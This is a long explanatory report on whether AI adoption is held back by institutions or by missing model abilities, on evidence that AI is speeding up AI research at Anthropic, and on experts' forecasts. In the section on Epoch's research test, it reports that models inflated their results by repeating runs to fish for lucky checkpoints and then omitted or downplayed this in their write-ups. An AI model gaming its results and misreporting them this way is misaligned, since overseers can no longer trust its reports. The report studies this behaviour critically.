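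The doctors' figures are hard to reconcile because the surveys asked about different things, and none of them shows how much patients' treatment changed. The figure for reasoning models is more informative. Use rose sharply as soon as GPT-5 started choosing between quick answers and long reasoning by itself. OpenAI removed the need for users to make that choice with a single product release, and no employer had to reorganise anything. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products matter as much as models, but it isn't an example of a barrier that takes decades to overcome.

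Two months later, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will spread gradually until someone builds what they call strong AGI, systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also thought it possible that AI would match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight at the end of 2029. Industries would hand over tasks as they became convinced that AI was reliable enough and as they built the necessary software and procedures, so both missing abilities and slow institutions would hold back use.

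Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position through the rapid progress of 2026. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that how fast AI affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. They want researchers to ask next whether regulators could make the trials faster.

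They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the framework. This is consistent, since the framework is about what happens after a model comes out. But it also means that only data on use and its effects can show they are wrong, and such data arrive slowly.

### Patel's case that the models are at fault

Patel reached his view by trying to use AI in a business with almost no bureaucracy. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) estimates that he spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, which were meant to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten and still pays people to do the work.

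Patel thinks this is because models don't improve with practice. An editor who joins his podcast notices what the audience likes, remembers which suggestions he rejected and gets better every month. A model can pick up some of his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends. Users can write the lessons down as instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one a written note about it. Notes work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, he found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

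Patel wrote in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, however long firms had to adapt. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even with no further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

In December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed slow diffusion as an explanation in so many words, calling it "cope". 

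Patel argues that an AI that could learn like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a firm's documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy of itself. Firms hire people all the time despite their bureaucracy, so he thinks they would surely take on such an AI. He infers that models lack the abilities needed to create broad economic value.

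Patel has since become much more optimistic about the speed of AI research. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still argues that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

The two explanations overlap more than either side suggests. Suppose an experienced claims handler knows that a certain plumber always bills for an extra hour, but nobody has written this down. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as the kind of unwritten knowledge that forces developers to work through organisations one at a time, while Patel would see it as something a new handler would pick up within weeks and a model would not. A model that learned on the job would remove this obstacle, so much of the disagreement is about how many other obstacles would remain.

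Some institutional delays would clearly remain even if AI models could learn on the job. People already can, and hiring more of them does not make a clinical trial finish early. Learning could even make approval harder, because a regulator can test a fixed model once but may have to keep retesting one that changes every week. Patel's comparison with hiring is most convincing for work that a firm could give to a new employee tomorrow without asking anyone outside the firm.

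### Freelance projects

Freelance work allows a fairly clean test of ability, because the client has already described the job and the worker doesn't need a committee's approval. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took the professionals about 29 hours on average. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

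In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 2025 result is strong evidence that missing abilities hold back use, because even a client with no bureaucracy who was keen to use AI would have had to reject nearly everything it produced. The 2026 result is harder to reconcile with Patel's explanation, since agents improved more than sixteenfold without learning on the job as people do. But the result is still consistent with his explanation, because a freelance project's brief and files contain everything the agent needs, so it doesn't have to remember what a client disliked last month.

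In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, carries over to messier real tasks. She suggested that the answer could help decide between their views. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% suggests that a good deal does carry over, unless developers trained their models on very similar projects.

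Such a jump could affect use quite suddenly. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $60. If the attempt fails, the client still pays the professional's $600.

| Success rate | Average cost with AI tried first | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | $65 more |
| 21% | $554 | $46 less |
| 41.3% | $432 | $168 less |

Trying AI first saves money if the AI succeeds more than 13% of the time. The best agent of October 2025 fell below that threshold, so a sensible client would have ignored AI, and an observer might have blamed the client's habits for the lack of use. A year later, the same client could save 28%. The calculation assumes that checking always catches bad work and that delays cost nothing, so the real threshold is probably higher.

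Someone must also write the instructions, which can be a large part of the work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Google wrote that the prompt ended up "many thousands of lines" long, as a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* pointed out. Google did not release the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much of the achievement came from the people who wrote it.

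### A research group's own work

Hong's trial, published on 17 November 2026, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, which is closer to ordinary employment. Graded by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the full standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

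Models can average 82% without a single pass because a manager can't use a report that is only mostly good. If the figures are right but the main finding doesn't appear until page nine, someone has to rewrite it. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out what mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

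That preference is especially a problem for Patel's kind of learning. An employee who can't tell that a colleague's report is better than their own has no reason to change. Even with a perfect memory, a model with this fault could practise for months and mostly learn to make its mistakes more consistently. A supervisor could correct it each time, but the firm would then save much less.

Epoch studies AI and is willing to use it, so slow institutions can't explain these failures. But Epoch is only one small organisation, with its own taste in research. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores supports Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks, though not their claim about organisations. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe a growing gap between AI's ability to do work with checkable answers and its ability to do open-ended work.

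### What happens when models improve and workplaces don't?

If slow organisations are the main obstacle, a much better model should do well in tests but change little inside an unchanged workplace. Firms that reorganise should pull ahead of those that don't, even with the same model. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, reorganising early should help little, and use should grow quickly wherever a new model is good enough and earlier ones were not. A better model that still lacks an essential ability, such as learning on the job, should not have this effect.

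| Observation | If organisations are the obstacle | If abilities are the obstacle | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same workplace, better model | Little extra benefit | Large benefit if the model gains what was missing | METR's pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up on one coding task |
| Same model, reorganised workplace | Large benefit | Little benefit | Firms with broader use do better, but cause and effect are unclear |
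| Eager employer with little bureaucracy | Can already hand over whole jobs | Still cannot | No model met Epoch's standard for employees |
| All firms, after a year of rapid progress | Use grows slowly | Use jumps where models become good enough | US adoption rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months |

The figures for all firms are consistent with both views. The share of firms using AI rose seven points, which is slow compared with the sixteenfold improvement on freelance projects, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But most of the rise came after early May, so use may be speeding up as models improve. The survey also counts a firm the same way whether it uses AI for one email or for half its work, so it would miss much of any increase in use within firms.

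National statistics don't show which explanation is right either. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. But Patel would also have expected these figures from models that cannot do whole jobs.

Radiology is better evidence that slow institutions, or at least something other than missing abilities, hold back use. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But radiologists also talk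 to colleagues, handle unusual patients and take responsibility for diagnoses, which may require abilities that nobody has tested, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Software, where AI has spread furthest, can't decide between the two explanations, because the work suits models and few regulators stand in the way.

For self-contained office work, evidence from the past year suggests that missing abilities were the main reason for low use up to late 2025. Agents failed 97.5% of freelance projects where no institution held them back. That explanation has weakened since, because agents can now do two projects in five, and an organisation that ignores them is passing up real savings. For work that depends on judgment or on knowing the employer, Epoch's trial suggests that lack of ability is still the first obstacle. In medicine and other tightly regulated fields, even if a model met every standard,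 its use would have to wait for the trials.

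## Does using AI in AI research speed up progress?

AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow down AI adoption at hospitals and insurers. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it finishes training, without asking a regulator or a client. If they use AI to find a better training method, they get a better model, which can help to find the next method, whereas an insurer that uses AI to settle claims just gets settled claims. In this one industry, wider use of AI directly produces more capable AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the effect is strong, forecasters who expect the next gains to come from better models and those who expect them to come from wider use could both be right about the same event.

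### From an idea to a better model

A researcher testing whether a model learns more when its hardest training problems come last has to write the code for the change, train small models with and without it, compare them, and decide whether to use the change in the next large training run. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

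AI speeds up some steps of research much more than others. If the coding takes five days, the experiment four and the analysis one, the project takes ten days. An AI agent that finishes the code in half a day makes the coding ten times as fast, but the project still takes five and a half days, so it is less than twice as fast overall. The researcher can use the free days to test several ideas at once, until the company runs out of chips for experiments. Someone also has to judge which results will hold up in a large run, where a mistake can waste months of computation. And if people have to check everything the AI did, the analysis may take two days instead of one.

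Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is generous because AI often writes longer code than people do.

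### When does the loop accelerate?

A simple model needs only two facts about research: better algorithms let the same chips do more work, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Imagine a company in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time the efficiency of its algorithms doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month doubles as well. Let *h* be the factor by which the effort needed for one doubling exceeds the effort needed for the doubling before it. If the latest doubling took a time T, the next one takes

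T × h / 2

If *h* is below 2, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, so progress accelerates. Above 2, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows but never stops.

A shortage of chips for experiments makes acceleration harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

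labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, compute means the computation available for research, mainly for running experiments. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, instead of 2. The loop then accelerates only if *h* is below 1.46. This limit may be slightly too strict, since more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that some experiments need.

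The table shows five successive doublings, in months, for invented values of *h*. The first doubling always takes four months.

| Case | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1.6, labour is all that matters | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| h = 2.5, labour is all that matters | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 32.8 |
| h = 1.6, experiments limited by chips | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 24.1 |

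In the first case, an endless series of doublings would take only 20 months. That can't happen, so something outside the model, such as a limit to how efficient an algorithm can be, would have to end the acceleration. In the third case, ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the first, but progress slows down instead of accelerating, solely because of the shortage of chips.

Researchers usually state the condition in terms of *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the model, r = 1/log₂ h, so an *h* of 1.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 1.5, and an *h* of 2.5 to about 0.76. The threshold for *r* is 1 if labour is the only input that matters. People still do part of the research and companies keep buying chips, so no company yet meets the model's conditions. Current data can be used to measure how much AI helps, but they are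 only weak evidence of what would happen after full automation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training computation in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).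 METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks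 less than its competitors do. It also matters whether unreleased models are counted, since Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress.

Much of the other evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on bottlenecks, the point that matters most in the model above. METR warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible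 interpretations.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

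Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. A private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

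At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, not independent confirmation that research has already doubled in speed.

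### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. But it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' labour about ten times as effective, according to an estimate by Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments also grows as before,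 the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour must become four to nine times as effective. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas have gone after several months of faster progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff's figure rests on their impressions. METR's first trial showed that software developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and people who build AI models may be even more enthusiastic about AI than those developers.

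Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. When AI makes a company's researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, so some of AI's apparent effect comes from the extra chips. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research computation both double beyond their usual growth, software progress also doubles, and labour contributes 55% of the effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this, because a company can buy chips for experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

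Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic would want to do, and only Anthropic's records of its spending on experiments could confirm it. But the argument matters for the future even if AI made the extra chips worth buying. A company can double the effective labour of its researchers overnight by installing a better model, while doubling its chips again takes money, factories and electricity.

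### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its research. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

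In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), an article about the laboratory's recovery. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

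Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year just to maintain its pace. AI could supply that extra effort and be a major factor in every new model while the index rises no faster than before. The loop may also have grown stronger after October, since the index could not include models Google DeepMind had not yet built. An index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, especially a remark about a comeback. So of the two companies that have reported in detail on their own acceleration, one found a large effect and the other found none. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, but the company may have been catching up after years of little progress.

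### Can AI do the research alone?

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, but no internet access.

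By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, which would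 use up much of the time the agents saved.

Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Models that already knew the idea still struggled to make it work, so coming up with it was not the only obstacle. The test covers a single invention, though. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

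Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a looser task. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote each paper had spent months on the same question, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

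The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly pointed out serious faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, nearly every failure recurred.

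The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, also expect AI to change society slowly. But the agents' papers broke basic submission rules, such as the length limit, and the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted them either.

Agents do much better on narrow tasks with an automatic score. For example, Prime Intellect has agents train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. It gives them a method that needs 3,290 steps and tells them only that a better one exists. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents in the company's speed tests beat the human baseline. In such tasks, an agent doesn't have to choose a research question, and it can try a change, read the score and try again hundreds of times.

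These tests are consistent with METR's assessment. An agent that writes code and tunes settings can help a researcher a great deal when the researcher chooses the question and rejects the bad results. METR's estimate is also about well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. But the simple model assumes that AI takes over the whole job, and the tests show that publicly available models could not do that as of mid-2026.

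### Would the loop run away?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, if the feedback has a fifth of the necessary strength, an improvement of 10 points leads to 2 more, then 0.4 more, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If it has a tenth, the total is 11.1. AI then speeds up progress somewhat but cannot sustain it without more people and chips.

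In September 2026, Naam argued that returns to AI research diminish sharply, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, but acknowledged that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

METR's assessment, six weeks later, weakened the last of these arguments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of their group's *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think it likely that, unless developers deliberately slow down, by some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI.

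But a large speed-up isn't enough to make progress keep accelerating. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the factor stayed there, progress would be faster but steady. For it to keep accelerating, the resulting models would have to raise the factor to 2, then 3, and so on, even as ideas got harder to find. METR's figure for one year of growth can't show whether that will happen.

Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, splits the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* to see what the assessment changes. A more capable model has to supply more research labour, the labour has to increase overall research effort, and the effort has to produce a still more capable model. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index brought a very large increase in labour. He also thinks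 the third is a bit stronger, since some of the faster progress seems to have come from research being easier than expected.

Davidson changed his mind least about the second link, where the shortage of chips matters. Progress doubled even though training computation did not grow faster, so the extreme view that extra labour barely helps is probably wrong. The milder view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace could still be right. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its experiments, the evidence against the extreme view is weaker. Davidson concludes that acceleration has become more likely but could still go either way.

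Some algorithms help only in large training runs, and the usual estimates of *r* come from years in which companies kept making their runs bigger. If part of the algorithms' benefit came from the extra scale, the estimates are too high for a future in which software improves quickly while the number of chips hardly changes.

Davidson agrees with the objection but thinks the error is small, and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the 2026 algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. A fair comparison would use a model trained with the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the 2026 algorithms are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

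A gain of 2.5 implies about three quarters of the growth rate of a gain of 3.3. This correction would lower an estimated *r* of 1.5 to 1.14, still above the threshold of 1, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.91, and the loop would fade. So even a modest correction can change the outcome if *r* is close to 1. Davidson expects the real correction to be small because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before the scale of training has changed much.

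The correction also leaves out algorithms that nobody would discover without larger training runs. Davidson accepts that progress could be much slower if these are important. He wants AI companies to publish how well their newest algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which they could measure with a single run.

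## What do researchers, executives and forecasters expect next?

Forecasts of when far more capable AI will arrive now depend largely on how much forecasters think AI can improve itself. Those who expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two tend to predict machines better than any human expert by about 2030, while those who expect more from new methods or wider adoption mostly give later dates. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people across the board, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work.

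| Person and role | Date | Main source of the next gains | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | AI-driven research | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI-driven research | AI does all AI research by itself in 2027 (slightly more likely than not) |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI-driven research | AI at least matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
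| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | Scaling, later AI-driven research | Human-level AI by early 2028 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | August 2026 | Better models | AGI by the end of 2026 |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | August 2026 | Application | Nvidia has at least ten digital workers for each human employee |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Scaling and new methods | AGI in five to ten years |
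| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | New methods | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | January 2025 | New methods | Language models no longer at the centre of AI systems by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | November 2026 | More than software alone | Full automation around 2040 |
| Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist | July 2026 | Application | Economic effects take decades |

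### How far could AI-driven research go?

Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree most about whether an intelligence explosion will, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research for long with a fixed stock of chips and roughly the same real-world data. To make about ten years of progress in six months, AI would have to become more efficient by many factors of ten before the returns ran out, and he thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that it would. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate, probably a lot, once AI does all the research. He also expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for far more data than a person needs, to disappear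 fairly quickly then.

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. A superintelligence could presumably do these things too, so Erdil's predictions could come true even if Kokotajlo is right. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that would be only mild evidence against Kokotajlo's view, because he puts the chance of full automation of research that year at only slightly better than even and says it might take until 2029.

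Christiano's forecast is the most extreme in the table. He thinks the current path has a one-in-three chance of leading within a year to superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up. He and Kokotajlo are both forecasting what happens if nobody slows down, so nobody will be able to score their forecasts properly if companies or governments do.

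### Why Patel changed his mind

In July 2025, on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027.

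Part of his evidence is how much AI companies already use AI in research. Besides METR's assessment of Anthropic, he cites the companies' own figures. Daily coding-agent use among the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from around $1,000 at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how fast the companies are handing work to AI, not how good the results are. A researcher who spends seven times as much on agents may get far less than seven times as many useful findings.

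Progress in mathematics also persuaded him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in October 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company profits from a better training recipe even if nobody understands why it works.

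Current models are good at persistent trial and error and at connecting known ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks much of AI research is this kind of work. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier.

Some critics doubted that AI research has clear enough goals for this. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied by pointing to pretraining loss and proposing other tests, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But o3 was much more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss, and the agents in Epoch AI's research test gamed their score even though it was clear.

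Patel still considers today's models worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he now expects AI doing AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the six or so years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects that progress to supply the missing abilities. If a shortage of chips prevents this, his old reasons for a later date still apply.

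### Amodei and Altman

Amodei's explanation of what drives progress changed during 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. He expected this ability to take longer to spread through society, so he predicted that AI would displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

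Around the middle of the year, Amodei still emphasised scaling, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if scaling laws hold for only a year or two longer, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, likewise attributes most of the intelligence in models to pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic are buying computation on a scale that fits this view. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in an August interview with Patel (no relation) that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for the two companies.

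By September, Amodei (2026) gave a different main cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, primarily because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called on companies to slow down, and argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay also revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If human-level AI does not arrive by early 2028, it may be because Amodei persuaded others to wait.

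Altman also expects capabilities to grow quickly, but has become less confident about how fast they will change the world. In the summer he said AGI was "very close", with GPT-5.6 near the threshold, and predicted that robots would have their ChatGPT moment in two to three years, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In August he admitted that AI was changing the world more slowly than he had thought it would, and discussed inertia in adoption, according to *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), 虎嗅's summary of another interview.

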